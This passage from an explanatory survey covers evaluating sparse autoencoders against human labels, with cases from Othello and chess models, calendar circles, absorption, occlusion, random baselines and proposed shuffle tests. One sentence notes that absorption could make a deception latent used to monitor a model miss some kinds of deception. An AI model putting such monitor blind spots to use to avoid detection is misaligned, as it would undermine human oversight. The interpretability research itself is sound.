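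$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

This reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers per square vector and two per content vector, using 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes. Compressing the separate probes to the same size with a standard method gave 85% accuracy.

The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, which was not in the labels. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, distance explained only 24%, so the method and the games alone don't account for the pattern. They don't claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and contents separately.

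### What SAEs found in board-game models

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, on Othello-GPT and a similar chess model, and compared the latents with labels only afterwards, whereas probes need labels from the start. The latents typically represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". To avoid a mismatch between relative and absolute colours, the researchers used only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" and "white" mean the same thing.

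Coverage counts only the best single latent for each property, but board reconstruction allows latents to work together. For each property, such as "there is a knight on f3", the researchers found all the latents with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the property if any of these latents fired, and calculated the F1 of the reconstructed board. These were the best scores for the contents of squares:

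| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The chess coverage was only 0.48, even though the probes show that the model contains almost all of this information in linear form. This makes it unlikely that the labels are irrelevant or that there is no structure to find, which are two of the four causes. The SAE may have divided the information differently from the labels, or it may have failed to recover it.

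The reconstruction score of 0.85 suggests that much of the gap arises because the latents divide the information differently from the labels. Karvonen and colleagues found many latents that were precise for a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Like "Mary, first" in the name task, such a latent misses many of the inputs that have the label, so its own F1 is low even if several such latents together identify the knight.

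But we can't tell from the 0.85 whether the configurations are features of the model. Training penalizes an SAE for every active latent, so the SAE can reduce its penalty by using one latent for two things that often occur together, as Shi and colleagues point out. Singh and colleagues' neurons show that the Othello model has units for patterns of several squares, but we have no similar evidence for these chess latents.

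Karvonen and colleagues interpret the remaining gap between 0.85 and the probes' 0.98 as information about the board that the SAEs failed to capture. The rule for rebuilding the board may instead be too strict, since it excludes any latent with a precision of 0.94. The researchers warn that other rules could give qualitatively different results.

The probes also help interpret low coverage of chess strategy labels. For "the player can give check", a linear probe had an F1 of 0.93, but the best coverage was 0.54, barely above the 0.52 for an untrained model. The model contained the information, so the low coverage suggests that the SAE failed or that the information was spread over many latents. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others, coverage was 0.38 and the probe's F1 was only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks well enough for an SAE to find them.

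A score can also suggest structure that isn't there. An SAE on the first layer of the chess model had a reconstruction score of 0.52, although probes find very little information about the board at that layer. Most pieces are still on their starting squares early in a game, so one can guess much of the board from a token's position in the list of moves. When the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. This second score is low because the layer lacks board structure.

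### Days on a circle

According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that the language model Mistral 7B arranges the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional part of its activations. The obvious labels, seven separate categories, suggest one direction for each day instead. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the months in Mistral 7B and one for years in GPT-2 Small.

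When the days of the week lie on a circle, Sunday can be as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Seven unrelated labels don't capture this. A dictionary could describe the circle by its two coordinates. Suppose the days are evenly spaced, with Monday at the far right and the others following anticlockwise. The vertical coordinate is then 0.78 for Tuesday, 0.97 for Wednesday, 0.43 for Thursday, and zero or negative for the rest. A latent for this coordinate that fires on Tuesday also fires on Wednesday, so if all days are equally common, its best possible F1 for Tuesday is 2/3.

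A dictionary with one latent for each day could score 1 on every label and still fail to show that the days form a circle. Something similar seems to happen in practice. Shi and colleagues report that when Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, individual latents responded to stretches of a curved structure instead of describing the whole. Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the last digit and others for the decade.

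Engels and colleagues tested whether the circles matter by copying only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. Engels and colleagues don't take this as proof that the models calculate with the circles.

The evidence for GPT-2 Small is weaker. The model has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly, about what random guessing would give. Engels and colleagues did not test its circles causally. Prieto and colleagues showed that compressing twelve correlated features, each with its own direction, can produce a similar circle. If language models do this, twelve separate labels for the months might be right, and the circle would be a side effect of how the model stores the features.

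Lee and colleagues mention a related result by Bai and colleagues, who studied a small transformer trained to multiply numbers. Its activations form one cluster for each digit, so labels such as "the digit is 7" are correct, but they leave out how the clusters are arranged. The clusters sit at the ten corners of a pentagonal prism, and each digit's corner reflects whether the digit is even or odd and its remainder after division by five. Together, these two properties determine the digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit with a remainder of 2.

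### Planets without Newton's laws

In each of these cases, researchers eventually found a description that fitted better than the obvious labels. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also describes a case in which they didn't. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

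$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The model's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, though one might expect the model to represent masses and forces. The researchers trained it further to predict the strength of the force, then searched for a formula that matched its answers. For one group of solar systems, the best formula was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. Four other groups each gave a different wrong formula. When the same procedure started from a predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

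The control shows that the test could have detected Newton's law, so the result is good evidence that this model doesn't rely on the physicist's variables when it learns a new task. The researchers conclude that the model uses different piecemeal rules for different groups of solar systems. But they don't identify those rules inside the model, and nobody has intervened on them. The case for unfamiliar structure is therefore much weaker here than in Othello, where adding a "mine" direction changed the predicted moves in the expected way.

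### Names that came later

Most of the structures that researchers identified were easy to name. Any Othello player would understand "mine", "yours" and "flipped", and people have long drawn the months in a circle. These cases show that the labels people choose in advance can be wrong for a model, but they give little support to the stronger thesis of Pierucci and colleagues that models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

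They don't refute it either, since researchers mostly look for structures they can describe. The 1,135 neurons in layer 5 of Othello-GPT that short rules don't predict well are candidates. But the method allowed at most four conditions in a row, so a neuron that needed five could fail the test even if its rule was ordinary. Singh and colleagues also mention features that vary continuously, which such rules fit poorly.

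## When the low score is deserved, and when a high score is not

Anyone who claims that a low-scoring SAE has found correct but unfamiliar features needs evidence beyond the low score, because a dictionary of random directions would also match few human labels. Nanda and colleagues had such evidence for a model trained on Othello. Linear probes became far more accurate when the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", and adding a "mine" direction changed the model's predicted moves. Without evidence like this, the simpler explanation is often that the method failed.

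### Occlusion

In the name task, Makelov and colleagues studied one component of GPT-2 Small whose activations contain both the answer (Mary in the earlier example) and the repeated name (John). The model uses both, since removing either one changed the gap between the log-probabilities of the two names by about 0.5.

Many of their SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for nearly every one of the 216 possible answers. For repeated names, no SAE had such latents for more than 22. Larger dictionaries, more training data, longer training and a wide range of sparsity penalties didn't fix this.

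The directions for answers were slightly longer than those for repeated names. To find out whether this was the cause, the researchers subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of the answer's direction from each activation:

$$x_\alpha = x - \alpha\, a_{\text{Mary}}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, SAEs trained on the altered activations found fewer of the answers and more of the repeated names.

This result makes it hard to defend the original SAEs, which missed the repeated names because of something else in the same activation. A low score could also arise if the model stored repeated names in unfamiliar groups. With groups of four, for example, the best latent for John would have an F1 of only 0.4. But the edit didn't change the directions for repeated names, so any such groups would still have been there afterwards.

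The training loss suggests how a small difference in length could matter so much. Take a feature of length $r$ at right angles to the others, and a latent whose column has length one. Leaving the feature out costs $r^2$ in squared error. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the best value for the latent is $r - \lambda/2$, and using it lowers the loss by

$$\left(r - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

If $\lambda$ is 1.6, a feature of length 1.1 lowers the loss by 0.09 and one of length 1.0 lowers it by 0.04, so a 10% difference in length more than doubles the benefit. This is a simplified calculation, and Makelov and colleagues didn't test it as an explanation.

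They did reproduce occlusion on artificial activations, each the sum of one longer and one shorter random direction. The SAEs easily found latents with an F1 above 0.9 for the longer directions, but less easily for the shorter ones. Lowering the F1 threshold shrank this difference and eventually eliminated it. Some occluded features may therefore be blurred rather than completely lost.

### Over-splitting

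In the same component, the SAEs split the order of the two names across ten or more latents, even though order has only two values. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same order. These sets mostly didn't overlap and had no clear meaning.

This was less clearly a failure. Similar latents appeared more often than chance when Makelov and colleagues changed the random seed or the training data, so the splits weren't just noise from one training run. They also point out that the best sparse description of the activations might not include a single feature for order.

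They then generated points in 100 dimensions around two centres, which lay on opposite sides of the origin at a distance of 2, and added standard normal noise in every dimension. The right answer seemed to be two latents, one for each centre, but an SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best two-latent SAE at every sparsity penalty they compared. This holds even with unlimited data.

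So the training objective can reward splitting even when there are only two groups. The average squared length of these points is 104, of which the centres contribute 4 and the noise 100, so the extra latents can lower the loss by rebuilding some of the noise. We don't know whether the variation within each order in GPT-2 Small is noise or something the model uses. One could test whether the split latents have different effects on the model's behaviour, but Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they do.

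### Absorption

A latent can also seem to match a label but miss some cases for no obvious reason. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how SAEs for Gemma-2-2B represent the first letters of words. One latent looked like a detector for words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did.

The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the activation. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", zeroing this latent changed the answer's score far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the part of the latent that pointed along the S probe, zeroing what remained had no significant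 effect.

They call this absorption, because the specific latent has taken over part of the general one. It follows from the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", with both of length one and at right angles, so that the activation for "short" is $s + t$. There are two ways to rebuild it:

| | Columns of the two latents | Latents that fire on "short" | Penalty |
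|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $s$ and $t$ | both, at 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | $s$ and $s + t$ | only the second, at 1 | 1 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty. If every column must have length one, the second latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is still a lower penalty than 2.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, active on 25%. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. Its recall was therefore 20/25, or 0.8, even though the label matched a true feature exactly.

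Absorption isn't obviously an error. The reconstruction loses nothing, and "short" always starts with S, so recording the letter separately is redundant. A library catalogue that lists a book under "sonnets" needn't also list it under "poems". Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use absorption to discover which of a model's features are special cases of others. We also don't know whether the general and specific features are separate in a real model. Shi and colleagues note that the reported absorption rates come from comparing latents with supervised probes, not with the model's own units.

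But researchers choose the sparsity penalty, so a code that is efficient under it needn't be the model's code. In the artificial test, the SAE stopped describing the true directions correctly when their co-occurrence changed, even though the directions themselves stayed the same. In Gemma, the S component of the "short" latent accounted for its effect on spelling. This suggests that the model used a general S direction for this word too, which the dictionary doesn't show. I would not extend that conclusion to every absorbed latent, since the detailed experiment covers only one.

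In the wider survey, the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger or sparser SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 0.35. That figure depends on hand-set thresholds and covers only first letters. It could also be too low, because the method counts a case only if one latent clearly dominates.

Absorption is a practical problem either way. Someone who uses a deception latent to monitor a model could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents. By contrast, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for capital L and another for small l, and they don't consider this kind of split a problem in itself. Both latents are easy to identify, and together they cover the label.

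### Losing to a plain probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran most of their tests on activations from Gemma-2-9B. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. When they added probes trained on SAE latents to the options, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

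The researchers expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a few meaningful latents should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They tried as few as two training examples, classes of very unequal size, and training data with up to half the labels corrupted. They also tested probes on altered data, such as text in another language. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

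A probe can do poorly because it relies on irrelevant latents, even when the SAE's dictionary contains a suitable one. One probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living-room latent improved the probe's results on altered data.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways to detect and steer 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Shi and colleagues report that supervised methods detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. For steering, the scores on a scale from 0 to 2 were:

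| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Rank-one finetuning of the activations | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 |

Part of the gap came from how the benchmark picked latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen later used labels to choose latents, SAE steering performed nearly as well as a finetuning method, but still worse than prompting.

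These comparisons are good evidence about usefulness. If someone already has labels for a concept and wants to detect it, a plain probe is usually the better choice. The comparisons are weaker evidence about whether a dictionary is correct, because a probe is trained on the label it is scored on, whereas an SAE is trained without it. A probe can also succeed on a property that the model doesn't use, since activations contain a lot of incidental information.

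The results with few examples count somewhat against the SAEs. If a dictionary had one accurate latent for each of these concepts, a few examples should often be enough to find it. But the concepts may not be single features in the model, and picking one latent out of many thousands is hard with little data.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

High scores can be just as misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 true features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use about 20 at a time, matching the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

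They compared TopK with three other designs: Matryoshka SAEs; BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of activations instead of for each activation; and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. When all features were equally common, these three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

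TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three designs failed on a solvable problem. Unfamiliar concepts can't explain their failure, because the researchers compared the latents with the true directions.

In a more realistic version, some features were active on about one input in 16 and others on as few as one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the rare features.

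The features in these tests occurred independently, unlike those in language. Korznikov and colleagues also tried the more structured data from SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created that benchmark, had found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered its features best, so the ranking of designs probably depends on the training settings.

### Random directions that score well

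For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions that had random parts:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when each latent fires are random and never change, although its threshold can.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

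If a metric measures whether an SAE has learned the right features, trained SAEs should clearly beat all three. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. Causal editing refers to RAVEL, which tests whether an edit changes one fact about a city but not others.

| | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
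|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For automated descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The paper's summary compares random baselines with trained SAEs, reporting 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing. No single random baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across all the models and layers in the study, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons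 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A latent can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any feature, so each latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any latent, but this assumes that the latent has to point exactly along the feature.

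A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature. Under that limit, the scores were still 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, which is stronger evidence that these metrics don't require accurate directions. Shi and colleagues add that the other parts of these SAEs still receive training. They also note that editing scores at the other two sites were close to 0.5 for both trained and random versions, so the test provides little evidence there.

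Random directions can do well partly because similar sentences have similar activations in a trained model, so even a random direction tends to pick out sentences with something in common. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed people the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences.

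Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. If random directions score nearly as well as an SAE, the SAE's score is weak evidence that it learned the right directions, but it doesn't show that the SAE is wrong. Other tests distinguish trained SAEs from random directions more clearly. In the editing tests by Makelov and colleagues, SAEs trained on the name task did much better than versions with random directions.

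### Untrained models

Researchers can also train the SAE as usual but randomise the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token.

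In many settings, automated descriptions scored almost as well for random models as for trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The difference was larger in the smallest models.

The descriptions of the random models' latents may well have been accurate. A random network still gives the same token similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that token, and "fires on the word 'river'" is a correct description of it. In the control, a token had no consistent activation, so the SAE could not find a latent like this. The high score is misleading only if we take it as evidence that the SAE found something the model learned.

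Heap and colleagues found a measure that did separate the trained models from the random ones. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens, which is 0 bits if the latent fires on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

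Not every metric has this weakness. In chess, SAEs reached much higher coverage on the trained model than on an untrained one. Bricken and colleagues found that automated descriptions also distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts are already rare and tied to particular words, so a random network can preserve them. A fork in chess depends on where several pieces stand, so it can't be identified from any single move in the list.

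### Telling a failure from a mismatch

A low score is most likely the method's fault if experiments show that the model uses the labeled property but the dictionary doesn't recover it, even from several latents together. The case is stronger if the missing features appear after a change that doesn't alter their own directions, as in occlusion, or if another method finds them in the same data.

| Pattern | What it suggests |
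|---|---|
| The model uses the label, but no small group of latents recovers it | The method probably failed |
| One latent does badly, but a few clear ones together do well | The labels may be broader than the features |
| Many latents without clear meaning share one attribute | Open, unless tests show whether the latents have different effects |
| A general latent is silent where a specific one fires | Probably an error if the model uses the general direction there |
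| A probe beats the SAE | The SAE is less useful for that label, but may still be correct |
| Random directions or an untrained model score about as high | The score is weak evidence of learned features |

A probe could predict the chess label "the player can give check", but no single latent could. We can't yet call this a failure, because we don't know whether the model uses this information to choose moves or whether several latents together could recover it.

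## Two statistical tests from network science, applied to features

Peel and colleagues designed their two tests for networks. One checks for irrelevant labels, and the other checks for labels that capture different structure. No published study appears to have applied either test to SAEs, so the versions for activations described here are proposals, though they draw heavily on published work on probes.

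### Do the labels describe the network?

The first test is the blockmodel entropy significance test (BESTest). It has three steps:

1. Group the nodes by their labels and estimate the chance of a link for each pair of groups, as in the SBM.
2. Calculate the entropy $H$, which is the number of bits needed to record the network if those chances are known.
3. Shuffle the labels among the nodes many times and recalculate the entropy each time.

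The p-value is the share of shuffles that describe the network at least as well as the real labels do:

$$p = \Pr[H(\text{shuffled}) \le H(\text{observed})]$$

Shuffling leaves the network and the group sizes as they were, and breaks only the connection between them. For a pair of nodes with a link probability of $\omega$, the entropy is

$$h(\omega) = -\omega \log_2 \omega - (1-\omega)\log_2(1-\omega)$$

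This is 0 bits if the link is certain or impossible, and 1 bit if the chance is 50%.

Suppose two offices have three people each, and everyone is friends with both colleagues in their own office and nobody in the other. The office labels determine every friendship, so the entropy is 0. If one person from each office swaps labels, the chance of a friendship becomes 1/3 within each group and 4/9 between them, and the entropy rises to 14.4 bits. There are 20 ways to assign the labels. Two of them reproduce the offices (one with the names exchanged), and the other 18 all give 14.4 bits, so $p$ is 2/20, or 0.1. Although the office labels predict every friendship, six people are too few to rule out chance.

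Peel and colleagues applied the test to 71 lawyers at one firm. There were three networks, for friendship, working on the same cases and giving advice, and five labels for each lawyer. These are the p-values under the plain SBM:

| | Status | Gender | Office | Practice | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | < 0.000001 | 0.034 | < 0.000001 | 0.033 | 0.134 |
| Shared cases | < 0.001 | 0.094 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 0.922 |
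| Advice | < 0.000001 | 0.010 | < 0.000001 | < 0.000001 | 0.205 |

Status means partner or associate, and practice means corporate law or litigation. Several labels are clearly relevant to the same network, so calling any one of them the ground truth would be arbitrary. The researchers conclude that all five labels are relevant, but this is doubtful for law school, because only one of the four versions of the model they tried gave that label a p-value below 0.05 in any network.

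The choice of model matters for other labels too. For gender in the advice network, $p$ rises from 0.010 to 0.205 with degree correction. Gender may have helped the plain model mainly by indicating how many links people have, which the degree-corrected model already accounts for.

The other data set had 307 genes from seven malaria parasites, with nine networks that linked genes sharing stretches of DNA. The label was the parasite that each gene came from. The p-values ranged from 0.020 to 0.588, and the researchers concluded that this label was irrelevant. One value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but nine independent tests of an irrelevant label would produce a value that low about 17% of the time. A label for the type of gene had a p-value below 0.00001 in every one of the same networks, so they did have structure that the test could detect.

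The test is very sensitive. On artificial networks, relevant labels passed it even when the communities were too weak for any algorithm to recover from the links alone.

### A version for activations

To adapt the test, we need a measure of how well labels describe activations. A simple choice is to group the activations by label, predict each one with the average of its group, and add up the squared errors. We then shuffle the labels and count how often the error is as low as before:

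$$p = \Pr[E(\text{shuffled}) \le E(\text{observed})]$$

If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, a lower error means fewer bits, so ranking by error gives the same p-value as ranking by entropy.

Suppose we have eight tokens and each activation is a single number. The four French tokens have activations of 6, 7, 9 and 10, and the other four have 1, 2, 4 and 5. If we predict each activation with its group's average, which is 8 for French and 3 for the rest, the squared errors add up to 20. Without labels, we would predict 5.5 for every token, and the squared errors would add up to 70. There are 70 ways to choose which four tokens get the label "French", and only two give a total error as low as 20, so $p$ is 2/70, or 0.029. Now suppose another label, "in the first half of the text", applies to the tokens with activations of 1, 5, 6 and 10. Both groups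 then have an average of 5.5, so the total error stays at 70 and $p$ is 1.

The group averages come from a paper by Makelov and colleagues, who built a dictionary from labels by taking the average activation for each label value and subtracting the overall average. They show that, with enough data, the resulting directions shrink to zero if a linear probe can't predict the label better than always guessing the most common value.

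The test can therefore miss a label that the model represents nonlinearly. In the simplified Othello example, a disc's owner and the player whose turn it is vary independently, so black and white discs have the same average activation and the test would find the colour labels irrelevant. As with gender in the law firm, a label is relevant or irrelevant only under a particular model of the structure.

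Another weakness of the squared error is that a few directions dominate the total if activations vary enormously along them, much as hubs dominate the plain SBM. Rescaling each direction by its variance would roughly correspond to degree correction.

### Choosing what to shuffle

Any two groups of tokens differ in many ways, so the result depends on which differences the shuffling preserves. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a version of this problem for probes. A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on might reflect grammatical information encoded in the model, or it might have memorised which words are nouns.

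To find out how much a probe could memorise, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" got the label "adverb", every "dog" was an adverb. They call this a control task. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

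| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on real labels, but the largest learned random labels nearly as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present.

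These results show a problem with shuffling labels token by token. A linear probe could predict many of the random word labels from activations, so the activations must differ systematically between those labels. The made-up labels would therefore probably count as relevant in a test that compares them with token-by-token shuffles. For a label such as "noun", it would be better to shuffle labels between words, so that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. The real label then has to describe the activations better than an arbitrary grouping of words does.

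*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity, because a word such as "run" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random label. A lookup table with no learned weights would then be an optimal solution, so the control task isn't much like the real task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe affects accuracy on a control task. Replacing the trained model with a random one substantially lowered this accuracy for all three probing methods tested. Selectivity therefore also penalises activations for recording which word they belong to. This matters less for the proposed test, where shuffling between words is meant to preserve the effect of word identity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks as a baseline for probes.

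Neighbouring tokens cause a similar problem. Suppose we have 10 documents of 100 tokens each, and five of the documents were published on a Monday. Tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, so the average activation in the Monday documents will differ from the average in the others just because the documents differ. Shuffling the labels token by token spreads every document across both groups, which makes their averages nearly identical. Compared with those shuffles, the day of publication would look highly significant.

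Shuffling the labels between whole documents fixes this. There are only 252 ways to choose five documents out of ten, so $p$ can't fall below 2/252, or about 0.008, however many tokens the documents contain. For labels that change within a document, one could shift the whole label sequence along the text by a random distance, which preserves most runs of identical labels.

### Counting bits in the other direction

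*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) also measures labels in bits, by counting how many it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way is to reveal the labels in batches and train a probe on the earlier batches to predict the next. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes 1 bit, and at 0.99 it takes only 0.014 bits.

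Suppose two probes both reach 97% accuracy, but one needs 100 examples and the other needs 10,000. The second probe uses more bits while it learns. The measure therefore captures both how easily a probe learns the label and how accurate it becomes. In the researchers' experiments, it was more informative and more stable than ordinary accuracy.

BESTest counts bits in the opposite direction and measures how well labels describe the network. The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose the activations are 512 independent numbers with the same variance, and the label determines one of them exactly. Someone who has the activations needs almost no extra bits for the label, but the label explains only 1/512 (about 0.2%) of the variation in the activations. For judging a dictionary, the number of extra bits shows whether a latent for the label is possible, and the share of variation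 explained shows how much that latent would improve an SAE's reconstruction.

### Relevant labels can still describe a model badly

A small p-value doesn't mean that a label explains much. With 100,000 independent one-number activations, a random two-way label would explain about 0.001% of the variance. A label that explained only 0.1% would therefore have an extremely small p-value. Anyone who uses this test should report the share of variance explained next to the p-value.

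A set of relevant labels can still fail. Makelov and colleagues built one dictionary from the first, second and third names in the prompt, which are Mary, John and John if Mary comes first and John is repeated. These labels contain all the information in another set of labels, which give the answer, the repeated name and the order. But when the researchers replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with reconstructions from the first dictionary, the model lost much more of its preference for the right name than it did with reconstructions from the other labels.

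They don't explain why, but the algebra suggests a reason. The dictionary has to build each activation by adding one vector for each label. This is enough to recover the answer, which is whichever of the first two names isn't repeated:

$$a_{\text{answer}} = a_{\text{first}} + a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{third}}$$

The reconstruction loses the order completely. The order depends on whether the third name matches the first or the second, and no single name carries this information. If Mary comes first, for example, she is equally likely to be the answer or the repeated name, so the best contribution each label can make to the order is zero. GPT-2 Small uses the order to determine which name to copy, so losing it could account for much of the damage.

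Each of the three labels would still pass the shuffling test. Mary is the answer in half of the sentences where her name comes first, so the average activation for "the first name is Mary" contains half of her answer vector. Finding the problem requires testing the labels as a set and checking what the model does with the reconstructions.

If someone testing labels as a set accidentally includes the same label twice, a dictionary of averages adds its vector twice, and the error is as large as if they had left the label out. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares unless the labels are independent, as theirs were.

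Even a label that explains a lot may describe something that the model doesn't use. ELMo, for example, can't have relied on the control tasks' random labels, which researchers invented after its training. Makelov and colleagues had stronger evidence that their model used what their main labels describe. They subtracted the vector for one label value and added the vector for another. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted the activation from a sentence that really had the new value.

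### Freeing nodes from their labels

The second test is for labels that are relevant but differ from the communities a method finds. Peel and colleagues extended the SBM to a model called the neoSBM, in which every node is either fixed to the group given by its label or free to join any group. Freeing a node has a cost, so the model does it only if the fit improves enough. The log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neoSBM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SBM}} + q\,\psi(\theta), \qquad \psi(\theta) = \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

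Here $q$ is the number of free nodes, and $\theta$ is the probability, set in advance, that a node is free. If $\theta$ is 0.1, $\psi$ is about −2.2, so freeing a node has to raise the SBM's log-likelihood by more than 2.2. The required increase falls to about 0.4 when $\theta$ is 0.4, and to zero when $\theta$ is 0.5. Raising $\theta$ step by step traces a path from the labels to the best communities.

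If the fit rises steadily along the path, the communities refine the labels. If it stays flat and then jumps, the search has moved from one good division to another, which suggests that the labels and the communities capture different aspects of the network.

Jumps happen when nodes need to move together. Suppose freeing one node raises the log-likelihood by 3, freeing two to nine raises it by no more than 3, and freeing ten raises it by 12. At a penalty of 2 per node, the model frees one node, for a net gain of 1, because freeing ten would incur a penalty of 20. Once the penalty drops below 1 per node, the model frees all ten at once.

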